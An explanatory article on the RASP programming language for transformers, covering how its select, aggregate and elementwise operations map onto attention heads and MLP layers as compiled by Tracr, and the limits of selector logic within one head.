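# RASP primitives and how they map onto attention heads and MLP layers

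## What is RASP, and which parts of a transformer does it describe?

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language for describing what a transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models, does to its input. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) and chose its few operations so that each corresponds to a part of the transformer. A RASP program for reversing a word or counting its letters is therefore also a sketch of a network that could do the same job, including how many layers it would need. Reversing a string takes one line of RASP, and checking three kinds of nested brackets takes about thirty.

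### A transformer in outline

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (letters, words or pieces of words) and returns a sequence of the same length. A chatbot produces longer text by running the network repeatedly, adding one new token to the input each time, but RASP describes a single run. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a manual for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, divides that run into three stages. First, an embedding turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector for the token's position. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and an unembedding turns the final vector at each position into an output.

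Hand-built transformers usually embed a value as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the slot for that value and 0 in every other slot. With the alphabet a, b, c, the letter b becomes (0, 1, 0). This is wasteful, since an alphabet of k symbols needs at least k slots. But the dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 when the symbols agree and 0 when they differ, so a neural network can use it to test for equality.

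Each layer contains one or more attention heads, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). The heads are the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. A head first computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position j, which gives one score for each pair. The softmax function converts the scores belonging to position i into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output at position i is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

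softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector and softmax works on one row at a time. For an input of n tokens, the matrix of weights has n rows and n columns. Row i lists how much position i draws on each position, itself included.

The MLP processes each position separately with the same weights, so its output at one position cannot depend on the vector at any other. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, adds an offset, sets the negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds another offset.

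The heads and the MLP each add their output to the vector already at a position, rather than overwriting it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which presents a Google DeepMind compiler from RASP programs to transformer weights, follows earlier interpretability research in calling this running sum the residual stream. The paper treats it as a kind of memory that holds results from early layers for later layers to use.

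RASP describes the encoder form of the transformer, in which each position can attend to positions before and after it. Models that generate text usually apply a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions. Some RASP programs need rewriting under that restriction, including the one that computes the length of the input, because early positions cannot attend to the end of the string.

### A counterpart to the finite automaton

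Before transformers, the standard network for text was the recurrent neural network, which reads its input token by token and updates an internal state at each step. Theorists already had an abstract machine that works this way, the finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another with each symbol. Drawing on this similarity, researchers extracted automata from trained recurrent networks, used automata to measure what such networks can do in practice, and built new networks around variants of automata.

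Weiss and colleagues wanted a comparable model for transformers. Earlier theoretical work had explored how powerful transformers are, but it had not supplied a model that a person could think or program in. The automaton was unsuitable because a transformer takes in its whole input at once, and its successive steps run through the network's layers instead of along the string. So their abstract model is a language whose programs are chains of operations on whole sequences.

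Writing a RASP program for a task is enough to show that a transformer can represent the task, and the program also gives other people a readable description of the solution. In 2020 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues described a hand-built transformer for strings with several kinds of bracket, where each kind has to balance but the kinds may interleave, so "([)]" is acceptable. Their description had to specify which dimension of the vectors held which partial result. A 23-line RASP program expresses the same solution for two kinds of bracket, and it compiles to the same size, two layers with three heads in total. RASP is intended only for tasks that someone could program in an ordinary language; Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a translation system in it.

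### Sequences, selectors and the four operations

A RASP computation on an input of length n contains only sequences of length n and n-by-n true/false matrices. It has no lists that grow and no single stored numbers, so even the constant 2 is a sequence with a 2 at every position.

Strictly, a program manipulates the functions that produce these objects. An s-op (sequence operator) is a function that takes an input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. A selector is a function that takes an input sequence and returns a true/false matrix saying which positions each position draws on. Two s-ops come from the input itself. The s-op *tokens* returns the input unchanged, and *indices* returns the position numbers, counting from zero:

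- tokens("hey") = [h, e, y]
- indices("hey") = [0, 1, 2]

RASP also provides *length*, which returns [3, 3, 3] on "hey", but computes it from its primitives. Everything else comes from four operations.

**Elementwise operations** apply a function separately at each position. Adding 1 to the position numbers gives (indices + 1)("hey") = [1, 2, 3]. Choosing between two values is also elementwise. For example, an expression that keeps the tokens at even positions and replaces those at odd positions with a dash turns "hello" into "h-l-o".

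**Select** builds a selector. It takes an s-op of keys, an s-op of queries and a condition, and tests the condition on every pair of a key and a query. For example, select(indices, indices, <) marks every pair in which the key's position number is smaller than the query's. On "hey" it returns this matrix:

| | key h (0) | key e (1) | key y (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **query h (0)** | F | F | F |
| **query e (1)** | T | F | F |
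| **query y (2)** | T | T | F |

Each letter selects the letters before it. Each row represents a query, the position receiving information, and each column represents a key, a position supplying it. Rush and Weiss (2023) state this convention explicitly in a tutorial also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*. The general formula in the 2021 paper reverses the two indices, although the paper's worked examples put queries in the rows. The key is the first argument, so "<" means that the key is less than the query. Swapping the arguments would make each letter select the letters after it.

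**Aggregate** takes a selector and an s-op and, for each row of the selector, averages the s-op's values at the selected positions. Applying the matrix above to [1, 2, 3] (indices + 1) gives [0, 1, 1.5]. The row for h selects nothing, so aggregate returns a default value, here 0. The row for e selects only the 1, and the row for y selects the 1 and the 2, which average to 1.5. When a row selects exactly one position, RASP passes the value through without averaging, so aggregate can move letters as well as numbers. For example, if every row selects position 1, aggregating the tokens of "hey" gives "eee".

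**Selector_width** counts, for each position, how many positions a selector picks out. The selector select(tokens, tokens, ==) matches each letter with every occurrence of the same letter. Its width on "hello" is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], because each l selects both l's and every other letter selects only itself. The result is a histogram of the input, with each letter's count given at every position where the letter occurs.

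### What a program may not do

RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), which reimplements the core of RASP in a few lines of Python, describes RASP programs as straight-line code, in which every line calls a core operation or another RASP program. For example, the obvious way to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s is to walk along the string and flip a flag at every 1. This takes n sequential steps for a string of n bits, so no RASP program can express it in that form.

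Selection is also pairwise. Whether position i selects position j depends only on the query value at i and the key value at j, just as an attention head's score for a pair depends on one query and one key. This rules out some simple-sounding selections. Suppose each gap in "a<<b" should take the nearest letter to its right. For the first gap, whether b is the nearest letter depends on what is at the second gap, so a single comparison of positions and letters cannot determine this. Rush and Weiss solve the problem in two layers. The first computes a running count of letters at every position, here [1, 1, 1, 2]. In the second, each gap selects the letter whose count is one more than its own, which for both gaps is b. Information about what lies between two positions must be in the key and query values before selection begins.

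In RASP, aggregation over a selector is the only way to move or combine information across positions. An ordinary program can copy the first element of a list directly to any position, but a RASP program needs a selector that picks position 0 in every row, followed by an aggregate. Each such transfer requires an attention head, and a transfer that uses the result of an earlier one must happen in a later layer, so a network size can be worked out from the program.

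### How closely the parts match

Lindner and colleagues write that the RASP constructs "roughly correspond" to parts of a transformer, and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) likewise presents its list of pairings as rough. The pairings are these:

| In RASP | What it produces | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| tokens, indices | the two starting sequences | token and position embeddings |
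| any s-op | a sequence of length n | part of the residual stream, across all n positions |
| elementwise operation | a new s-op | MLP |
| select | a selector, n by n | the attention pattern of a head |
| aggregate | a new s-op | the head's averaging of values |
| selector_width | a new s-op of counts | no single part: one or two heads and an MLP |

The caution is justified because, as the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) points out, the 2021 paper discusses how RASP relates to the architecture but doesn't prove any relationship between them. Some differences between RASP and real transformers are harmless simplifications. For instance, a program does not specify how wide the residual stream must be, and RASP has no operation for layer normalisation, which real transformers use to rescale vectors between steps. Tracr's networks omit layer normalisation. Other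 differences affect what we can conclude from a program.

One of them concerns rows that select nothing, like the row for h above. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a real head cannot give every position zero weight. The standard remedy is to place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the input, written § in the examples, as in "§hello". Tracr requires this token, and its heads put their weight on § when no other position qualifies. Trained models sometimes behave in a similar way. The token also helps with counting: selector_width, which counts selected positions, needs one head with it and two without.

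In other respects RASP is more permissive than a transformer. A program can combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", which has no clear parallel in an attention head. Zhou and colleagues call RASP "too expressive" for their goal of predicting what transformers learn. It allows arbitrarily complicated elementwise functions, as well as arithmetic on position numbers, which may require different weights for inputs of different lengths. A RASP program is good evidence that suitable weights exist for inputs up to some length, but much weaker evidence that training would find them.

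RASP is also narrower than a transformer in how it weights positions. A selector either selects a position or doesn't, so aggregate weights the selected positions equally, whereas softmax can give one position 70 per cent of the weight and another 30.

Later dialects change RASP to make its match with transformers exact. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) restricts RASP to true/false values. Programs in that dialect translate into transformers whose heads each attend to a single position, and vice versa. These transformers cannot count well enough to decide whether a string of bits has more 1s than 0s. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead uses D-RASP, in which a selector holds numerical scores and aggregate applies softmax to them. Huang and colleagues proved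 that any transformer built like GPT-2 has an exactly equivalent D-RASP program, provided that its layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation. That program can be exponentially larger than the network, so they then prune it, looking for a small part that still reproduces the network's behaviour.

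## How do select and aggregate become an attention head?

An attention head uses one set of weights to determine how much each position attends to every other position, and another to determine what information each position receives. Compiling a RASP program means encoding the selector in the first set and the aggregated value in the second.

To find the two sets, stack the residual stream vectors as the rows of a matrix x, with one row per position. The head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get the queries and by a matrix W_K to get the keys, so the score between positions i and j is x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d. W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, so we can fold them and the √d into a single matrix, W_QK. The other half of the head works the same way. A matrix W_V extracts the values, an output matrix W_O writes their average back into the residual stream, and the product of the two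 is W_OV. The whole head then computes

softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) x W_OV

Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, builds its heads in this form. It turns each selector into a W_QK and each aggregate into a W_OV, and splits these products into the usual four matrices only at the end.

### Writing a condition into W_QK

An s-op with three possible values, a, b and c, can be stored as one-hot vectors and used for both keys and queries. Multiplying a one-hot row vector by a matrix M picks out one row of M, and multiplying that row by a one-hot column vector picks out one entry. M therefore works as a lookup table of scores. If the query position holds b and the key position holds c, the score is the entry in row b, column c.

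To build a selector, put a 1 in M wherever the condition holds and a 0 everywhere else. For equality, that gives the identity matrix. For "the key is smaller than the query" on the numbers 0 to 3, it gives a triangular matrix:

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **query 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

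The rows and columns of M stand for values, not positions. M is part of the network's weights and never changes, whereas the selector has a row for each position of the current input. On the input "203", for instance, the token 2 selects only the middle position, because 0 is the only smaller token. M and the selector look alike for select(indices, indices, <) because the value at each position is the position number.

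Once the values are one-hot, every condition is equally easy to write as a matrix M of 0s and 1s. Moving the 1s of the identity matrix one step off the diagonal makes each position select the one before it. M can also encode a rule with no pattern, such as an arbitrary list of which letters select which. M fills a small block of the full W_QK. Its rows line up with the residual stream dimensions that store the query s-op, and its columns with those that store the key s-op. The entries outside that block are zero, so nothing else in the residual stream affects the scores.

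### From scores to equal weights

Softmax exponentiates each score and then divides by the total, so with scores of 0 and 1, a selected position would get only e, or about 2.7, times the weight of an unselected one. Tracr therefore multiplies every score by 100, which raises this ratio to e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. The factor of 100 is the inverse of the temperature, the number that scores are divided by before softmax. A lower temperature makes softmax sharper.

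The last row of the earlier example on "hey", where y averages 1 and 2 to get 1.5, shows what the factor does. Tracr's input also includes the BOS token §, which has a score of 1/2 and here holds the value 0. Before scaling, the scores for y's row are 1/2 for §, 1 for h, 1 for e and 0 for y itself. Softmax turns them into these weights:

| Inverse temperature | § | h | e | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
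| 1 | 0.204 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.124 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 0.4983 | 0.4983 | 0.00002 | 1.495 |
| 100 | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.5 |

At 100, the weight on § and y is nonzero but far too small to show up in 32-bit arithmetic.

The inverse temperature needs no extra component, because a trained network could reach the same sharpness with large weights. Making W_Q and W_K each ten times larger, for example, multiplies every score by 100. Weiss and colleagues describe the pattern slightly differently: unselected pairs get strongly negative scores, and selected pairs get higher scores that are all similar. The two descriptions are equivalent because adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. They cite 2020 work by William Merrill and colleagues to support the idea that transformers have such attention patterns.

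### Rows that select nothing

The first letter of "hey" selects nothing, so RASP returns 0 for it. Without §, a head would give all three letters a score of 0, and softmax would turn those scores into equal weights. The output would then be 2, the average of the whole list. Raising the inverse temperature doesn't help, since 100 times 0 is still 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it produces the same weights when no letter is selected as when all of them are.

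This is why § gets a score of 1/2. Tracr reserves two dimensions of the residual stream, one that holds a 1 at every position and one that holds a 1 only at §. W_QK pairs the first dimension on the query side with the second on the key side through an entry of 1/2, which adds 1/2 to the score of § in every row. After scaling, § scores 50. If a row selects anything, the selected positions score 100, so § gets almost no weight. If a row selects nothing, the other positions score 0, so § gets almost all the weight. The head then returns the value stored at §, which is 0 unless something has written to that slot.

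Any number strictly between 0 and 1 would work in principle, but 1/2 leaves the same margin on both sides. A score of 1 instead makes § an extra member of every selected group, and Tracr uses this to count positions for selector_width.

### What W_OV carries

Once the attention weights are right, W_OV only has to copy the value from one part of the residual stream to another. One of Tracr's demonstration programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x. On "xacx" it returns [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input embeddings. An MLP sets the thirteenth to 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere. The head then averages that dimension over the current position and all earlier ones, and writes the result into the fourteenth. At the third position, the head puts a weight of 1/3 on each of x, a and c, and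 the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3. W_OV needs only one non-zero entry, which connects dimension 13 to dimension 14.

Tracr stores a numerical s-op as the size of one dimension, as in this example, and a categorical s-op as a one-hot vector. Averaging works for numbers, since the average of 1 and 2 is another number, but generally not for categories. If a head selects one a and one c, the average of their one-hot vectors is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which isn't a letter. Storing the letters as numbers would be worse, because with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the average of a and c is b. So Tracr allows a head to carry categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token. When it attends to exactly one, the average is just that token's vector.

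The vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) is still useful as three separate numbers, which give the share of each letter among the selected positions. The program has to specify which reading to use, and Tracr requires programmers to mark any s-op they want stored as a number. Numerical results also have to go through an MLP before a later selector can use them, because Tracr's heads accept only categorical keys and queries.

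Since the attention weights don't depend on what W_OV copies, one head can aggregate several values with the same selector. The program for interleaved brackets described earlier keeps running fractions of four symbols, the opening and closing forms of two kinds of bracket. All four fractions average over the same positions, so one head can compute them together, with four non-zero entries in W_OV. Weiss and colleagues list this merging as an optimisation for aggregates in the same layer. Two aggregates can't be merged if one needs the result of the other. A RASP program can still reuse the selector, but a second head has to compute the same attention pattern again in a later layer.

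### Can a narrow head do the same?

One objection to calling select a natural transformer operation is that one-hot tables are enormous. The rank of W_QK (its number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed d, the length of a key vector, and an identity matrix for m values has rank m. To test equality between words from a 50,000-word vocabulary this way, a head would need key vectors with 50,000 entries, far more than heads in real models have. There is a good answer to this objection for equality, but a weaker one for comparisons.

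Suppose we store each value as a plain number, in a single dimension. Multiplying the query by the key is no use as a test of equality, because larger keys always win: a query of 2 gives keys 1, 2 and 3 the scores 2, 4 and 6. We want a score that peaks when the two numbers match, such as −(q − k)². Expanding this gives

−(q − k)² = −q² + 2qk − k²

The −q² term is the same for every key in the row, so it cancels in the softmax and the score 2qk − k² is enough. For a query of 2, the three keys now score 3, 4 and 3. The head only needs two-dimensional key vectors, but it can't compute k² because keys are a linear function of the residual stream. An earlier MLP or the embedding has to store k² alongside k.

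This score finds the nearest key, even if no key equals the query. With whole numbers, a match scores q² and the closest miss scores q² − 1, so to handle queries without a match, § would need a score of about q² − 1/2. This last score depends on the query, so the network must also store q².

One-hot vectors avoid the squares because they all have length 1, and so do points on a unit circle. A comment under *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses such points to test equality with two-dimensional key vectors, however large the vocabulary. With n words, the head maps word number m to the point m/n of the way round the circle. The dot product of two points is largest when they coincide. A third dimension can hold a default score for the BOS token, just below 1, so that only a perfect match beats it.

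Saving width this way reduces precision, which the comment explicitly sets aside. With 100 words, neighbouring points have a dot product of about 0.998, only 0.002 below that of an exact match. At Tracr's inverse temperature of 100, each neighbouring word would still get 82 per cent as much weight as the correct one. Getting the same margin as Tracr's one-hot vectors would take an inverse temperature of around 50,000, and the gap in dot product shrinks with the square of the vocabulary size.

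Some evidence suggests that training tends to produce compact encodings when other encodings are also possible. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program that sorts numbers by computing each one's target position and moving it there. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a projection that squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The researchers traced the difference to the target position, which the original stored as a one-hot vector. The compressed network used a single dimension for it, which suggests that it had switched to a number. This is one small network, but its encoding changed even though the training left very little room to change the algorithm.

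Comparisons are harder to compress because they usually select several keys, and equal weights require equal scores. The score q − k is positive exactly when the key is smaller than the query, but it varies among those keys. A query of 5 gives keys 1, 2 and 4 the scores 4, 3 and 1, so at a low temperature nearly all the weight goes to key 1.

A narrow head can only approximate this selector. Suppose a table of scores makes each of m numbers select all the smaller ones with equal weight. The selected keys in each row then share a score, and we can subtract that score from the whole row. (The smallest number selects nothing, so we subtract anything larger than its scores from its row.) The entries for smaller keys are now 0 and all the others are negative, which gives a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal and therefore rank m. Subtracting one constant from each row changes the rank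 by at most 1, so the original table had rank at least m − 1, which is too high for a narrow head.

Many models don't need extra weights for the most common comparison, though, because a causal mask already limits each position to itself and earlier ones. A head with equal scores everywhere then averages over those positions, so Tracr, in its causal mode, can compile the program for the fraction of x's without the triangular block. Comparisons between token values, such as those in a sorting program, still need a large block of weights.

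### What happens on long inputs

However low the temperature, every unselected position keeps a little weight, and on a long input these scraps add up. If one position is selected and its scaled score is ahead of the rest by g, its weight on an input of n tokens is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻ᵍ)

With a lead of 10, the selected position gets 96 per cent of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 18 per cent among 100,000. Any fixed lead eventually becomes too small, because the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the input length to keep the weight constant. In *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) use this argument against the common belief that trained networks contain circuits that make the same sharp selections on all kinds of input.

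For compiled networks the problem is only theoretical. Tracr's lead of 100 would keep attention on the selected tokens until the input had around 10⁴³ tokens, and even the lead of 50 that § has in an empty row would be enough beyond 10²¹. A trained head with a smaller lead could behave like a selector at the lengths it saw in training but spread its attention over other tokens at longer ones. So select fairly describes what a head can do at a given length, but we need further evidence to show that a particular head keeps doing it as the input grows.

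### Graded weights in D-RASP

The variables of D-RASP, the dialect of Huang and colleagues with numerical selectors, hold a vector at each position, starting with one-hot vectors for the token and the position. The select operation takes a key variable k, a query variable q and a matrix A, and returns a real number for every pair of positions:

α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Here i is the position receiving information and s the position supplying it. When the variables are one-hot, A is the lookup table from before, except that its entries can be any real numbers. A second form of select leaves out the query and scores each position by its key alone. Aggregate then takes a selector α and a variable w and computes a softmax average:

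v(i) = Σ a(i, s) w(s), where a(i, s) = exp α(i, s) / Σ exp α(i, s′)

Both sums run over positions up to and including i, as in a model with a causal mask. Aggregate can also take several selectors and add their scores before applying softmax, which is how a D-RASP program describes a head that responds to both tokens and positions.

If the entries of A are all 0 or 100, these definitions give practically the same equal weights as RASP, apart from the mask and the empty rows. Other entries give graded weights. For example, a position whose score is log 3 higher than another's gets three times the weight.

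Graded scores can also express preferences, which a true/false condition can't. Suppose each position should copy from the most recent earlier position that satisfies some condition. A RASP selector can select every qualifying position, but it can't choose the latest one in the same step because it evaluates each pair of positions separately. In D-RASP, one selector can add 1,000 to the score of every qualifying position, and another can add 10 for each step along the input. On inputs of up to 100 tokens, the latest qualifying position then gets nearly all the weight. Because of this limit in RASP, Weiss and colleagues' best program for two kinds of nested bracket needs an extra operation, select-best, which they describe as reflecting the power that softmax gives to attention.

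Unequal weights alone don't always let a program compute more functions. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP programs compute exactly the same functions as programs in C-RASP, a dialect that produces only counts and true/false values, when the D-RASP programs don't use positions, their matrix entries are all logarithms of positive fractions or minus infinity, and their results are rounded to a fixed precision. Intuitively, giving a token three times the weight has the same effect on an average as counting it three times.

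## Can one head carry out "and", "or" and "not" on selectors?

A single head can negate a selector and can join selectors with "and", but it can't carry out most cases of "or". RASP lets a programmer combine selectors freely with all three operations and use the result wherever a plain selector would go. Weiss and colleagues count one head for each aggregate, however many selectors went into it. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), which defines C-RASP, lists this among RASP's strong assumptions, because a RASP selector doesn't have to come from the dot product of a query and a key.

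Combining selectors is easy when they use the same inputs. In one example from the 2021 paper, every position selects position 1 and its mirror image at the other end of the input. Both conditions test the key's position, and the first doesn't depend on the query, so one select can test whether the key "is 1 or equals the query". Tracr supports only combinations of this kind, but Lindner and colleagues could still write programs for every task in the 2021 paper.

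The difficulty starts when the conditions use different s-ops. Suppose the tokens are playing cards, and the residual stream stores each card's suit in four one-hot slots and its rank in another thirteen. The input is 7♥ 9♥ 7♠ 9♠, and the example uses the row where 7♥ is the query.

### Flipping signs and adding scores

To negate a selector, Lindner and colleagues flip the sign of its score matrix. The selector "same suit" gives the four cards scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. After the flip, the scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0, so the two spades share the attention. The BOS token § now needs a score of −1/2, halfway between −1 and 0, so that it still gets the attention when a row selects nothing.

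For "and", the head adds the two score matrices. A card that satisfies both conditions scores 2, and any other card scores at most 1. Setting the score of § to 3/2 separates the two groups:

| | § | 7♥ | 9♥ | 7♠ | 9♠ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same suit** | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Same rank** | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total score** | 3/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weight at temperature 1/100** | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

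In a row where no card satisfies both conditions, the best card scores 1 and nearly all the weight goes to §.

The same method works for longer lists of conditions. With k conditions, a fully matching key scores k, and § gets k − 1/2. The 2021 program for three kinds of nested bracket joins four conditions this way to find the opening bracket that belongs to each closing one. If a condition is negative, the head subtracts its score. For example, "same suit and not same rank" gives 9♥ a score of 1 and the other three cards 0 or less, so § needs a score of 1/2. Joining conditions this way also keeps the key vectors short. They need 17 entries here, because the head reads the four suit slots and the thirteen rank slots side by side.

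The first version of the Tracr paper wrongly concluded that a single head can't compute the logical "and" of two general selectors. Lindner and colleagues had proved that no score matrix can produce this "and" directly, with a score of 1 where both selectors hold and 0 everywhere else. But the head only needs the right weights after softmax, and at a low temperature a score of 1 gets almost no weight when another score in the row is 3/2 or 2. Gurkenglas, a reader on the forum LessWrong, pointed out the mistake and is thanked in the final version, which has the construction above.

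### Why the sum fails for "or"

Now suppose 7♥ should select every card with the same suit or the same rank, so that 7♥, 9♥ and 7♠ each get a third of the weight. Keeping the summed scores and lowering § to 1/2 lets a card that meets one condition outscore §, but it doesn't make the weights equal, because the cards still score 2, 1, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1/100, 7♥ outweighs each of the two cards that meet one condition by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ and takes practically all the attention. If the head is averaging ranks, it returns 7 instead of RASP's answer of (7 + 9 + 7)/3, or about 7.67.

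A higher temperature doesn't help. At temperature T, 7♥ outweighs 9♥ by a factor of e^(1/T), and 9♥ outweighs 9♠ by the same factor. That factor would have to be close to 1 to give 7♥ and 9♥ equal weight, but very large to ignore 9♠.

A head can't compute "A or B" by negating "neither A nor B", even though that is what "A or B" means logically. It can compute "neither A nor B" by adding the two negated matrices and giving § a score of −1/2, but flipping the sign of that sum just brings back the original sum. Negation works on a plain selector because its scores have only two levels. The scores for "neither" have three levels, 0, −1 and −2. Softmax makes the lower two equally negligible, but negation puts them at the top, where the difference between them affects the attention weights. Similarly, a head can apply "and" to a list of conditions, but it can't then negate the result.

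The unequal weights are harmless in some programs. If a program only checks whether any card matches on suit or rank, the head can average a value that is 1 at every card and 0 at §. The result is 1 if there is a match and 0 if there isn't, regardless of how the head divides its weight among the matching cards.

### Lemma F.1

Lindner and colleagues prove in Lemma F.1 that, in general, no other score matrix can do better than the sum. They assume that the inputs to the two conditions occupy separate subspaces of the residual stream, as suits and ranks do here. The head may use any scores on those inputs and any score for §, with a temperature approaching zero. If it gives equal weight to all the keys that satisfy A or B, and no weight to the others, then either one of the conditions is constant (always true or always false) or both conditions factor. A condition factors if it consists of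 one test on the query and a separate test on the key. For example, "the query is a heart and the key is a spade" factors, but "same suit" doesn't, because the keys that qualify depend on the query's suit.

A head can only add up contributions from the separate inputs. Its score for two cards is a sum of four terms, one for each pairing of the query's suit or rank with the key's suit or rank. Huang and colleagues split the first-layer heads of a GPT-2-style model in the same way, with tokens and positions in place of suits and ranks. D-RASP can combine the four resulting selectors only by adding them.

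With the query fixed at 7♥, changing the key from a heart to a spade therefore changes the score by the same amount whatever the key's rank. The cards 7♥ and 7♠ both qualify, so they must have equal scores, and that amount must be zero. But then 9♥ and 9♠ also have equal scores, although the head should select the first and ignore the second. The proof of the lemma extends this comparison to different queries and shows that any two queries that each select at least one key under condition A would have to select the same keys. This is possible only if A factors. Swapping A and B gives the same result for B.

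Lindner and colleagues leave three kinds of exception open, one of which is when both conditions factor. The four-card argument rules out some of these cases too. "The key is a heart or the key is a seven" factors, since it tests only the key, but 7♥, 7♠ and 9♥ would again need equal scores and 9♠ a lower one. So factoring is necessary but not sufficient for a general "or" in one head.

Another exception arises when some combinations of values never occur. Suppose the input never repeats a card, and each card should select the *other* cards with its suit or rank. Only the card itself matches on both, so the head can add a third table that subtracts 3 from the score of a position's own card. Every other card matches on at most one, so all the cards that should be selected get the same score. For the query 7♥, the scores are then −1, 1, 1 and 0, and with § at 1/2 the head gives 9♥ and 7♠ half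 the weight each.

The last exception covers selectors that share some of their inputs. If they share both the query and the key, rewriting them as one condition solves the problem, as in the mirror-image example. Lindner and colleagues don't settle what happens when the selectors share only one.

### Storing pairs of values

The lemma no longer applies if the residual stream encodes the two inputs jointly. An MLP can combine suit and rank into a single one-hot vector with 52 slots, one for each card. The head then has one s-op for its queries and one for its keys, and M becomes a 52-by-52 lookup table that can express any condition on a pair of cards.

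This requires more width, because the numbers of values multiply. Suits and ranks take 4 + 13 = 17 slots when stored separately and 4 × 13 = 52 when stored as pairs. For 100 possible tokens and 100 positions, the number of slots grows from 200 to 10,000. Lindner and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using the method in larger circuits. The head also has to be wider, because the 52-by-52 table of 0s and 1s for "same suit or same rank" has matrix rank 52. To reproduce it exactly, the head needs key vectors with 52 entries, about three times as many as for "and".

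*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* contains a related construction that doesn't always need a slot for every pair. It splits a combined condition into m cases, of which at most one can be true for any query and key. Each case pairs a test on the query with a test on the key. An MLP runs these tests at every position and stores the results in m slots for queries and m for keys. The head multiplies each query result by the corresponding key result and adds the products. The total is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the selected positions have equal scores.

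The required size of m depends on the condition. "The key is a heart or the key is a seven" needs only one case, because an MLP can evaluate the whole condition at each key and store the result as a single true/false value. For other conditions, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of true/false values involved. The same paper shows that any program in its true/false dialect can be rewritten so that its scores don't depend on the query, but this can make the program exponentially longer.

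### What this means for head counts

One head per aggregate is enough for selectors that use only "and" and "not" on plain conditions, although the head may need longer key vectors. With "or", one head may still be enough, but only if an MLP has prepared its inputs. That can add a layer, because each transformer layer runs its heads before its MLP.

The extra layer is often unnecessary. If an earlier layer computed one of the inputs, the MLP in that layer can usually build the pairs. The embedding can supply a pair such as suit and rank, since both depend only on the token. It can't supply pairs of tokens and positions, because it adds separate vectors for the two. So the problem is worst for a first-layer head that has to use "or" to combine a condition on tokens with one on positions.

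A second head can sometimes replace the earlier MLP. One head selects the cards of the same suit, and the other selects those of the same rank but a different suit. These groups don't overlap, so a later MLP can combine their averages into the average over both. The MLP has to weight each average by the size of its group, so the heads must also supply those sizes.

The programs in the 2021 paper use "or" between selectors only in sorting, in the program that ranks tokens by frequency (which calls the sorting program), and in the construction of selector_width. The other programs join selectors only with "and", so their combined selectors don't need more heads than Weiss and colleagues count.

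## What does an elementwise operation require of the MLP?

An elementwise operation requires an MLP with enough hidden units, but RASP doesn't specify how many. The hidden units are the entries of the vector between the MLP's two matrices, and a step called ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

RASP allows any function as an elementwise operation. Weiss and colleagues justify this with the universal approximation theorem, which Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989.

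### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, like the MLP in a transformer. For any margin of error and any Borel-measurable function, which includes practically everything a programmer could write, some network stays within that margin except on a set of inputs whose probability can be as small as we like. The exception is needed because an MLP's output is continuous, so it can't match a sudden jump exactly. Hornik's hidden units had an S-shaped response, which two ReLU units can imitate, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) starts flat at 0, rises to 1, and then stays flat.

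The theorem doesn't bound the number of hidden units or the size of the weights, and it doesn't imply that training would find suitable weights. Weiss and colleagues say the input and hidden dimensions must be "sufficiently large", but they leave deriving the MLP weights outside the scope of their work. Their predicted size (L, H) therefore has no term for width.

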